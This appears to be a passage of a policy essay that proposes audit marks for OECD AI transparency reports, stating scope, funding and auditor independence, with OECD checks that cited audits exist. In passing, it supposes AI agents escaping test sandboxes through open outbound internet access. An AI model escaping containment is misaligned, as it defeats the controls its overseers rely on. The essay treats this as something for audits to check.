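In its 2025 report, OpenAI said that an independent third party audits its security measures at least once a year, including how it manages vulnerabilities. OpenAI did not name the auditor or give a date or any findings in that answer. Those details would have let readers judge how much weight to give the claim. They would also have shown readers that the claim concerned security and was not evidence about, for example, how well OpenAI tests for biological risks.

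A good mark would give readers far more detail than a badge with the word "audited". It might state that a named firm examined 150 agent tests in March 2026, found outbound internet access open in three, and confirmed in April that the developer had closed it.

The main danger is that readers will assume an audit covered more than it did. Anthropic has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate is good evidence that the company has processes for assessing and handling AI risks, but not that an agent cannot escape from a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for external review of its Risk Reports, with sections on selecting reviewers and the access they get. A mark for that review would mean something different from one for the certificate, so each mark needs a stated scope.

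Auditors also depend on the companies that choose and pay them. Financial auditors do too, but they can lose their licences for bad work and have established accounting standards to apply, while AI safety auditors have no comparably settled standards. The mark should therefore show who paid for the audit and whether the auditor was free to publish its findings. If the developer could edit the findings, readers should treat them more like the developer's own claims.

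The marks would need checking as well, because a company could invent or exaggerate an audit as easily as any other answer. Without repeating the audit, the OECD could use its existing power to request supporting information and ask the auditor to confirm the date, scope and main findings. This would be modest work for a few dozen reports a year, and it would extend the OECD's checks from whether a link opens to whether the cited audit exists and matches the company's description.

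Small organisations might worry that leaving audit fields blank would make them look careless. The OECD could reduce this worry by asking only frontier developers to fill in the fields and making them optional for everyone else. From 2028, developers covered by the Illinois law will have an annual audit to cite, so filling in the fields would take them little extra work. Readers could then reasonably ask a frontier developer why it had left a field blank, without reading much into a blank field in a school's report.
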